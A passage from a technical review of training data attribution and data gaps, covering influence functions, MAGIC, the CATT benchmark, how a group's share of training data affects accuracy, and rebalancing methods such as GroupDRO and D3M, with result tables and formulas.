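| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores did not predict retraining from scratch at all. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't require predicting retraining, and they show that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF as the target for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates of group influence against the PBRF instead of retraining.

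This defence doesn't help much with data gaps, because blaming a failure on a gap means predicting what a new round of training would do. The PBRF describes how the current pet classifier would change if it had to do worse on one snow photo while otherwise staying the same. A classifier trained from scratch without that photo, or with 2,000 more like it, may turn out quite different.

### Chance between training runs

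Retraining can be a poor standard even when researchers do it properly, partly because training involves chance, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stressed in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). In the experiment with 50 facts, the original model answered all of them correctly, but when Yu and colleagues retrained on the complete dataset with different random seeds, the new models averaged only 86%. Someone who removed some data, retrained once and compared the result with the original model could have blamed the removal for a 14-point drop that was due to chance. Yu and colleagues avoided this by comparing each result with a model retrained on all the data.

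Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but the variance comes from the training procedure and no score can remove it.

The variance also makes single examples very hard to study. Suppose the loss on a snow cat varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing one training photo raises it by 0.01 on average. To measure that effect with a standard error of 0.005, a developer would need 7,200 runs with the photo and 7,200 without it. If removing 100 similar photos raises the loss by 1, a few runs of each kind are enough to detect the effect. Data gaps involve whole groups of examples, so retraining is a more practical way to test for them than the leave-one-out literature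 might suggest.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the final model depends only on the data. It then estimates how that particular training run would have ended with different data.

Give each training example a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, with 1 for an example that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Let f(w) be the loss of the final model on the test example. MAGIC predicts

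f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i) · (w_i − 1)

Influence functions use the same approximation but estimate the derivatives from the curvature at the end of training. MAGIC computes them exactly by working backwards through the run. It starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how the weights of that step's examples affected the next set of parameters and adds their contribution to the total. It then calculates how the test loss depends on the parameters before that step. Storing every set of parameters would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

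A run of two steps shows what this captures. Let the model be a single number θ that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training point. It first trains on a point at 10, with weight w₁, and then on a point at 0, with weight w₂. It ends at

θ = 5w₁ · (1 − w₂/2)

which is 2.5 when both weights are 1. The derivatives are 2.5 for w₁ and −2.5 for w₂. Removing the first point should therefore take θ to 0, and removing the second should take it to 5, and both predictions are exactly right. For removing both points, the prediction is 2.5, but the true result is 0, because the effects of the two points depend on each other. In the opposite order, the model would end at 5 and the point at 0 would have no influence at all. A formula that looks only at the end of training can't take this order into account.

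When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an average LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of the other methods were off by at least an order of magnitude. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the other methods don't follow the particular training run whose changes they had to predict. Still, chance-level results on a language model are a serious reason to doubt the scores that developers already use on such models.

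For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this is about 15 minutes on one GPU, which is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single test photo. MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. A developer with 60 misclassified snow photos could avoid most of the extra compute by attributing their average loss, since MAGIC can attribute any single number computed from the model.

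The predictions become less accurate as more of the training data is removed, and the LDS is noticeably lower at 20%. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weights has only a small effect on the derivatives. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but the scores then omit the influence of the data used in those steps.

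For data gaps, the main limitation is that the tests only removed random examples. In principle, a developer could insert candidate photos into the training run with a weight of 0 and calculate the effect of raising that weight. But filling a gap might mean adding thousands of similar photos, and the straight-line approximation would probably be poor for such a large change. Studying a gap also requires the average effect over many training runs. MAGIC could estimate this by repeating the calculation for several random seeds, which would take several times as much computation.

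### Models trained with and without a property

Random removals test whether a method predicts the size of an effect, but not whether its top-ranked examples are relevant to the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested relevance by training language models from scratch, the largest on 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical construction, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences with that property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because the removed sentences probably made the difference on those questions.

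A typical question tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence might have a high influence score for the correct version only because it mentions boys, so the researchers subtracted its score for the incorrect version. They checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models trained with and without the relevant sentences, and the best precision among three influence methods. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar questions.

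| Property | Accuracy with all text (%) | Accuracy without the property (%) | Best precision in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Words such as "anymore" after a negation | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Word order in questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
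| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

These precisions are far above chance for most properties, and many of the other sentences near the top were indirectly relevant. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". But the precisions are still much too low for a developer to treat the top-ranked sentences as the cause of a behaviour.

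Facts were the hardest case. A sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Among the Wikipedia model's top ten sentences under K-FAC, the most consistent of the three influence methods, only 19% mentioned both parts, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as a place name and a date. The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

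Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It identified sentences with reflexives perfectly, since it only had to look for "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other properties. Earlier studies of facts, which they review, were less favourable to influence methods. In one, keyword search was better at finding the sentences that stated a fact. In another, which used models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, the documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases.

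The effect of removing facts matters most for diagnosing data gaps. The researchers tested only facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They removed every sentence they could find that contained both parts, and also sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare. Accuracy fell by just 3.7 percentage points on the mixed text and 3.2 points on Wikipedia.

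These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of the 3,221 facts when the relevant sentences were missing. Its net drop of 3.2 points is only about 100 facts, so it must have gained roughly 160 others. One reason for the gains is that wrong answers disappeared along with the right ones. A model that has hardly seen the word "Warsaw" is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

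A shortage of sentences that state a fact is a weak explanation for a model getting it wrong. A model trained without such sentences still gave many of the answers that the full model got right, perhaps because it could guess them from related text or because the filter had missed some sentences. The full Wikipedia model also got almost 80% of the facts wrong, despite at least ten joint mentions of each. More mentions might have helped, but these results don't show by how much. The grammar results are better evidence that a model depends on particular examples, because removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy on reflexives and on words like "anymore" almost to the level of guessing.

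### Fifty documents that state the same fact

Real text often repeats a fact in many ways. To study how this repetition affects attribution, Yu and colleagues built CATT, a benchmark in which they control exactly what the training data contains. They invented functions that each return a constant value, had a language model write documents about them in various styles, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the documents. The function names were new to the model, so it could have learned the values only from these documents.

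The researchers used 50 such functions and varied the number of documents about each from 1 to 50. For a function with N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, longer gradient lists | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
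| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Part of the fall comes from how TRAK compresses gradients, since it did much better when it compressed each one to 127,000 numbers instead of the usual 4,000. But its recall still fell at the larger size, and EK-FAC's recall fell too.

Low scores for repeated documents can be correct by the leave-one-out standard, because no single one of the 50 is essential. But they are still misleading for a developer looking for data gaps, who may find a fact in hardly any of the top-ranked documents and conclude that the data lacks it, when it appears 50 times.

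Some of the failures had a simpler cause: short decoys that the researchers added to the training data. Each decoy copied the form of the question but described a different function. With the decoys present, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, however many real documents there were. Keyword search still found 89% to 100% of the relevant documents.

### The factor that hides confident tokens

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, −ln p, where p is now the probability of the correct token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the usual loss is −1/p times the gradient of p. For the negative log-odds, the multiplier is −1/(p(1 − p)). Therefore

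gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) · gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p))

The factor (1 − p) halves the gradient when p is 0.5 and reduces it to a hundredth when p is 0.99. By the end of training, the model may predict a function's value almost with certainty, so the token it learned the answer from contributes almost nothing to the score. Less predictable words elsewhere in the document contribute much more, though they are irrelevant to the question. The document's score is an average over all its tokens, usually more than 200, so the few useful ones have little effect on it.

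TRAK already works with log-odds, but its formula also has a factor of (1 − p), here based on the average probability of a document's tokens. This factor was about 0.2 for the decoys, which the model predicted poorly, and less than 0.01 for the real documents, which it had memorised. The decoys therefore had more than 20 times the weight, and TRAK ranked a decoy first for every question.

The researchers tried two corrections. They changed the loss to the negative log-odds when computing gradients, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In a test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, a method that simply multiplies gradients had a recall of 0.01 without either correction. Averaging the top ten scores alone raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the two corrections together improved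 the recall of six methods by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

TRAK was an exception, as dropping its extra factor barely changed its recall without decoys, which remained 0.07 at 50 documents per fact. Results were also weaker on a harder task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects by their properties. EK-FAC's recall on this task rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while keyword search still found every relevant document.

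Keyword search did so well partly because the questions shared distinctive words with the relevant documents. It takes seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler methods for 5,000 documents took 39 hours. Developers working with text should therefore try keyword search first, though it doesn't help with photos that have no captions.

The corrections also improved agreement with retraining. In the experiment with 50 real facts, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30 points without the corrections and by 46 points with both. For TRAK, omitting the extra factor increased the drop from 8 points to 40. The retraining results are important because a method could do better at retrieval just by favouring texts that look like the question. Keyword search found 76% of the examples that stated each fact, but removing its selection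 lowered accuracy by only 15 points.

The corrected EK-FAC selection contained just 28% of those examples. Removing the selection also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same type, but hardly affected other types of fact. Yu and colleagues conclude that the selection included examples that teach the model how to answer a type of question. A model could therefore get one person's birthplace wrong because it has seen too few examples about other people's birthplaces. A developer who counted only the sentences about that person would not notice the gap.

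## Does more data for a failing group help it?

The most direct test of a suspected data gap is to change the failing group's share of the training data, retrain, and measure accuracy on that group. Most researchers who do this study reallocation, where the training set stays the same size and every extra snow photo replaces another photo. Developers more often plan an addition, for example collecting 2,000 new snow photos and keeping all the existing photos. Results about reallocation don't always carry over to additions.

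### Where a group's share matters

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases on chest X-rays. Each training set had 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% showed women. Men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in how common the diseases were can't explain the results. Across 20 random splits of the data, networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When either group made up only 25% of the images, average performance on that group was still significantly lower than with equal shares. The pattern was the same with two other types of network and a second X-ray collection.

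Raising a group's share of the training data from 50% to 100% made no significant difference to performance on that group. A network trained on 48,568 X-rays of women read women's X-rays no better than one trained on the same number split evenly between women and men. Adding images of women helped more than adding images of men only when the training set had few images of women.

For facts in language models, more data keeps helping over a much wider range. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim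 Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of link in Pythia-12B and in the other models it tested whose training data is public.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the model had already got most of those wrong.

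A little more data might not help much. Across questions, BLOOM scored roughly ten percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in documents. If the same holds for a single question, five times as many documents would add about seven points. More text from the web might also leave rare facts rare, since how common each fact was correlated closely across five large text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Giving the model a relevant Wikipedia passage with the question, which requires no change to the training data, helped most on rare facts.

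Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested what happens when a model gets more documents about a fact. They took early versions of OLMo 2 and found facts that the model was about to learn in the next stretch of training. They moved the documents that mention both parts of those facts into the current stretch, replacing unrelated documents. Accuracy on the facts rose in every case but never reached 100%, although the original model got all of them right one stretch later, so other text must contribute too. The number of mentions also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will learn a particular fact. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that had just appeared more than 1,000 times in its training data and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

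### Where it matters less

Some medical experiments seem to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* used the same two X-ray collections, with one image per patient and training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. The share of women affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it didn't explain the gap between men and women. On the first collection, networks detected collapsed lungs better in men even when they had trained only on women. On the second, the gap was reversed. When the researchers tested each network on the collection it hadn't trained on, they found a large gap only on images from the first collection, the same collection that showed a large gap for networks trained on it. The cause is therefore probably something particular to those images or their labels. The chest drains that Olesen and colleagues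 studied are one candidate.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found a clearer exception. They trained networks to outline organs on abdominal CT scans, using equally sized training sets of only men or only women. On one collection of scans, networks trained on men outlined women's left kidneys 1.25% better, on a standard measure of overlap, than networks trained on women did. On another, networks trained on women did about 6% worse on men's kidneys.

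Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety among the training scans matters more than the patients' sex. In the second collection, men's kidneys had a standard deviation in volume of 80 mL, compared with 69 mL for women's, so training on the men's scans may have prepared a network better for both sexes. The evidence is only a correlation across a few training sets, but if the suggestion is right, counting the women in a dataset is a poor way to find out what it lacks.

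### A formula with two kinds of data

Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as a·m^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c, where m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. This formula can describe both kinds of result. Reallocation changes m but not n. If a is large, the group's share of the data matters a great deal. If a is close to zero, only the total matters, and adding images of men reduces error on women about as much as adding images of women.

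Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, and the results varied. In one dataset, a network sorted photos of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves through the air or on land. The fitted b was close to zero, so adding animal photos barely improved accuracy on vehicles. When a model predicted ratings from book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from a given genre.

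The formula also gives the shares that minimise overall error for a fixed n. At the best split, one more photo has to bring the same benefit in every group, since otherwise moving a photo between groups would reduce the error. Let w be the group's share of the photos that the model will meet in use, and suppose p is the same for every group. Then w·a·m^(−p−1) must be equal across groups, which makes the best training share proportional to

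(w·a)^(1/(p+1))

For the pet classifier, snow appears in 2% of photos. If p is one half and a is the same for snow and other photos, overall accuracy is highest when about 7% of the training photos show snow. So even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should often give a small group more than its natural share.

However, the fits are too unstable to give exact targets. For one genre of book review, the estimated floor c was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72. In a simulated collection effort, the researchers drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, fitted the formula to each, and calculated which mix of two genres would minimise the loss on the worse-off genre in a new dataset. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. On average, the recommended mixes still gave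 a lower worst-group loss than equal or natural shares did, so the formula may be useful as a rough guide.

### Eleven mixes of the same size

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a group's share of the training data will matter. They trained models on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned each model on one of 11 sets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They used four datasets (coloured digits, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and online comments) and divided each into groups in several ways, for example by the patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray.

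For each group, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the group's share of the training data. The slope is the predicted change in accuracy when that share goes from 0% to 100%. Across the three real datasets, slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table shows some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each division.

| Dataset and division | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning the last layer only |
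|---|---|---|
| Skin photos, by source | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments, by mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin photos, by place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin photos, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| X-rays, by view (front or side) | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, by portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-rays, by age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin photos, at random | −1.0 | −0.1 |

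The random division shows that a slope of about one point in the skin dataset can arise by chance. The slopes may understate how much a group's share matters, because every model's first round of training already included both groups. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects on the loss were about ten times as large as with last-layer fine-tuning. The effects were also about twice as steep near shares of 0% and 100% as over the whole range, and a group with a suspected data gap usually has a share close to 0%.

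Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit. A group's scarcity in the first round of training did not correlate significantly with its slope in any of the real datasets. Low initial accuracy predicted a benefit for X-rays and comments, but not for skin photos. Label imbalance within the group was a significant predictor only for comments. So a developer who sees that a group is rare and has a high error rate still doesn't know whether a larger share of the training data would help it.

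### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, which says that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the group differently from other examples with the same label. A classifier's last layer receives only the embedding of each photo. If the embeddings of cats in snow are distributed just like those of other cats, the last layer can't treat the two differently, and training on either kind has the same effect.

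They measure the difference with total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all regions S

Here P(S) and Q(S) are the probabilities that an embedding from each group falls in region S. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only three regions. Embeddings of cats in snow fall in them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and embeddings of other cats 20%, 30% and 50%. The largest difference is in the first region, so the distance is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

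The paper proves a theorem about two classifiers that share the same embeddings but whose last layers trained on different mixes. If the distance between snow photos and other photos is at most ε among cats and at most ε among dogs, then

|A₁(snow) − A₂(snow)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

where A₁ and A₂ are the two classifiers' accuracies, with cats and dogs counting equally. If ε is 0.05 and the classifiers are equally accurate overall, their accuracies in snow can differ by at most ten points.

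The proof uses the fact that a last layer assigns a region of the embedding space to "cat". The layer's accuracy on cats in snow is the probability that their embeddings fall in that region. This probability is within ε of the probability for all cats, and the same holds for dogs, so each classifier's accuracy in snow is within ε of its overall accuracy. The accuracies of two classifiers in snow therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy.

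The theorem doesn't cover large distances. Cats in snow might have embeddings of their own that the classifier already labels correctly, and then their share of the data would hardly matter. The theorem also requires fixed embeddings, so it doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, which produced the largest slopes. Alloula and colleagues found that the distances barely changed during full fine-tuning, which may be why they saw the same pattern there.

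The experiments also differ from the theorem in that they estimate the distance separately for each number in the embedding and average the results. Two groups can match on each number and still differ in how the numbers vary together, so a low estimate does not guarantee a small ε.

### Does separation predict who benefits?

The cleanest test used the coloured digits, where the task was to tell even numbers from odd. Red and green digits had similar embeddings, while the embeddings of digits below five were about twice as far from those of the higher digits. As predicted, the share of red digits made almost no difference, but accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when their share became small. Both divisions had equal shares, equal initial accuracy and the same balance of labels, so this difference could not have been predicted from any of the three common explanations.

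In the three real datasets, greater separation between groups was associated with greater sensitivity to a group's share of the training data. With full fine-tuning and training from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. These results are encouraging, but each correlation is based on only 5 to 11 divisions of a dataset. In the skin dataset, even the measured distance between random halves was above 0.25, probably because there were few test photos.

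The researchers tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by adding a penalty in the first round of training that pulled the two X-ray views' average embeddings together. The measured distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of a group's share fell from 1.0 percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. This is weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, because the effect was already small and a less accurate model might respond less to its training mix for other reasons. The theorem doesn't explain the result, since it allows a difference of more than 100 points at a distance of 0.87.

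The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on over a million images. Their embeddings separated X-rays most strongly by view and type of scanner, then by age, ethnicity and sex. Alloula and colleagues therefore predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner would help more than balancing it by sex or race. Balancing by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The gain is about 3 points in the paper's text but 2 in the caption of its main chart. In the appendix, it is just over 3 for one model and about 3 for the other under a different kind of fine-tuning.

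Measuring distances between embeddings takes far less work than training models on 11 mixes. It could help a developer decide which groups to balance first, but it requires a group label for each example.

### Replacing photos and adding them

Alloula and colleagues leave testing the effect of adding data to future work, and their results can't show whether a group has a data gap. A slope of zero means that a snow photo helps accuracy in snow about as much as the photo it replaces, but both might help a lot.

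Suppose a is zero in the formula, so that only the total number of photos matters, and q is one half. The classifier has 10,000 training photos and a 30% error rate in snow, including a floor of 10 points. Replacing 2,000 ordinary photos with snow photos leaves the error rate at 30%. Adding 2,000 snow photos lowers it to 28.3%, and adding 30,000 lowers it to 20%. Snow therefore meets the definition of a data gap, although ordinary photos would fill it equally well. If b were zero instead, adding snow photos would reduce the error rate in snow exactly as much as swapping in the same number, but only the swap would take photos away from other groups.

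Adding new data can also fail to help a group even when reallocating existing data has worked. The extra photos in a reallocation experiment usually come from the same collection as the rest, while new data often comes from somewhere else. Tan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, data from every source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every source lowered it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Averaged over hospitals, the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, while the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing the hospital with the most similar patients did not reliably help.

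Some of this variation is probably noise. Each test set had 400 patients, and at one hospital fewer than 2% of patients were Black, so a single patient could change that group's accuracy by more than ten points.

The best predictor of whether new data improved a group's accuracy was whether it brought the model's share of positive predictions closer to the group's true share of positive cases. The link is partly arithmetic, because a model's error rate can't be lower than the difference between those two shares. Developers also have to retrain with the new data to find out whether the difference has shrunk, and by then they can measure accuracy directly.

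More data can even make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues removed one study's photos, all benign, from a collection of skin lesion photos. They had made up 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. AUROC on photos from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, possibly because the mix of benign and malignant lesions in training was then closer to the mix in those photos. Their formula can't describe this because none of its terms grows with n.

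To find out whether a classifier that does poorly in snow needs snow photos or just more photos, a developer can train two new classifiers. One is trained on the old photos plus 2,000 snow photos, and the other on the old photos plus 2,000 ordinary ones from the same source. If both improve on the original equally in snow, the original needed more data, but not snow photos in particular.

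## What a successful fix proves

Suppose a developer adds photos of cats in snow to the training data and retrains the pet classifier. On 50 test photos of cats in snow, its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The classifier may have improved because it had previously seen too few cats in snow. But the new photos also weakened the link between snow and dogs and made the training set larger, and retraining on the old data might have produced a better classifier by chance. To find out why accuracy rose, the developer has to compare this change with others.

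### Ways to rebalance the data

Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws training examples so that each group appears equally often. GroupDRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues used to improve their CelebA networks, changes what training minimises. If L_g is the average loss on group g, it minimises

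max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g

where the weights q_g can't be negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm gradually shifts weight towards the groups that currently have high losses.

These methods need a group label for every training example, although subsampling and reweighting can balance classes instead of groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains without group labels. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first misclassified are repeated many times. The assumption is that these are mostly examples where a misleading feature gives the wrong answer.

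Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's embeddings and fits only a new last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) balances the held-out data by class instead, which removes the need for group labels.

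If training a new last layer fixes a failure, the network had probably already learned the features it needed, and a shortage of photos to learn them from wasn't the main problem. But the network may still use the misleading feature even if its score improves. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in medical data that retraining the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

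### How much balancing achieves

Simple balancing does nearly as well as more complex methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares seven methods on four datasets. In CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair. In Waterbirds, it has to tell land birds from water birds when the birds have been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it has to decide whether an online comment is toxic.

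The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each. They then used held-out data, called a validation set, to choose the best settings and when to stop training. The table shows the worst-group accuracy (%), averaged across the four datasets, for two ways of making this choice.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
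|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Subsampling by class | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

GroupDRO leads only because of MultiNLI; on the other three datasets, it averaged 81.3%, while subsampling by group averaged 82.2%. Group labels helped most when used to choose the model. Reweighting by group instead of by class gained about two points, while choosing the model by worst-group accuracy gained between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Standard training gained nearly 16 points this way without any change to the training data.

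This makes the size of an improvement hard to interpret. With standard training on CelebA hair colour, Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, while Sagawa and colleagues reached 41.1%. A repair that reached 80% would be a gain of 38.9 points over the lower figure but only 0.3 points over the higher one. A fair comparison requires as much effort tuning the original model as tuning the repaired one.

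The subsampling results also show that a failing group can improve without new data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training photos, so subsampling left only 224 of 4,795. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. In CelebA it rose from 79.7% to 85.6%, although subsampling discarded about 97% of the images. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which is probably why so few photos were enough. Idrissi and colleagues question the usual advice to "just collect more data" for improving worst-group accuracy. More photos of the smallest group might still have helped, but they didn't test this.

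Reweighting was more sensitive to training settings than subsampling. When the researchers allowed only weak penalties on large parameters and no early stopping, reweighting by group lost 12 points on average and subsampling by group lost 1.5. A possible reason comes from logistic regression. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it, whatever their weights. Subsampling can remove those examples and so move the boundary. A developer who reweights a rare group and sees no improvement may have trained for too long, so the result doesn't show that the group's share of the training data is irrelevant.

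### Removing harmful examples with D3M

Instead of removing examples at random, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* selects the most harmful ones in four steps:

1. Use TRAK to score every training example for its effect on each validation example.
2. Average these scores over the validation examples in each group. This gives a score s_gi for the effect of training example i on group g.
3. Combine the group scores into A_i = Σ_g e^(L_g) · s_gi / Σ_g e^(L_g), where L_g is the original model's loss on group g.
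4. Remove every training example with a negative A_i and retrain.

The exponentials give more weight to groups with high losses. If two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A training photo that scores −0.2 for the first group and 0.3 for the second then has a combined score of 0.73 × (−0.2) + 0.27 × 0.3 = −0.065. D3M removes this photo, even though it helps the second group more than it harms the first.

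A version called AUTO-D3M needs no group labels. It assumes that the examples in a failing group depend on different training data from the rest of their class. For each class, it stacks the TRAK scores of the validation examples into a matrix and finds the top principal component, the direction in which the scores vary most. It splits the class along this direction so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of the examples, then runs D3M with these groups. On MultiNLI, the researchers looked through the components and picked the one that captured negation, so the method wasn't fully automatic there.

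The next table gives worst-group accuracies (%) from the D3M paper. In the CelebA age task, a network sorts faces into young and old.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA age | CelebA hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
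| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Reweighting by group | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Subsampling by group | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

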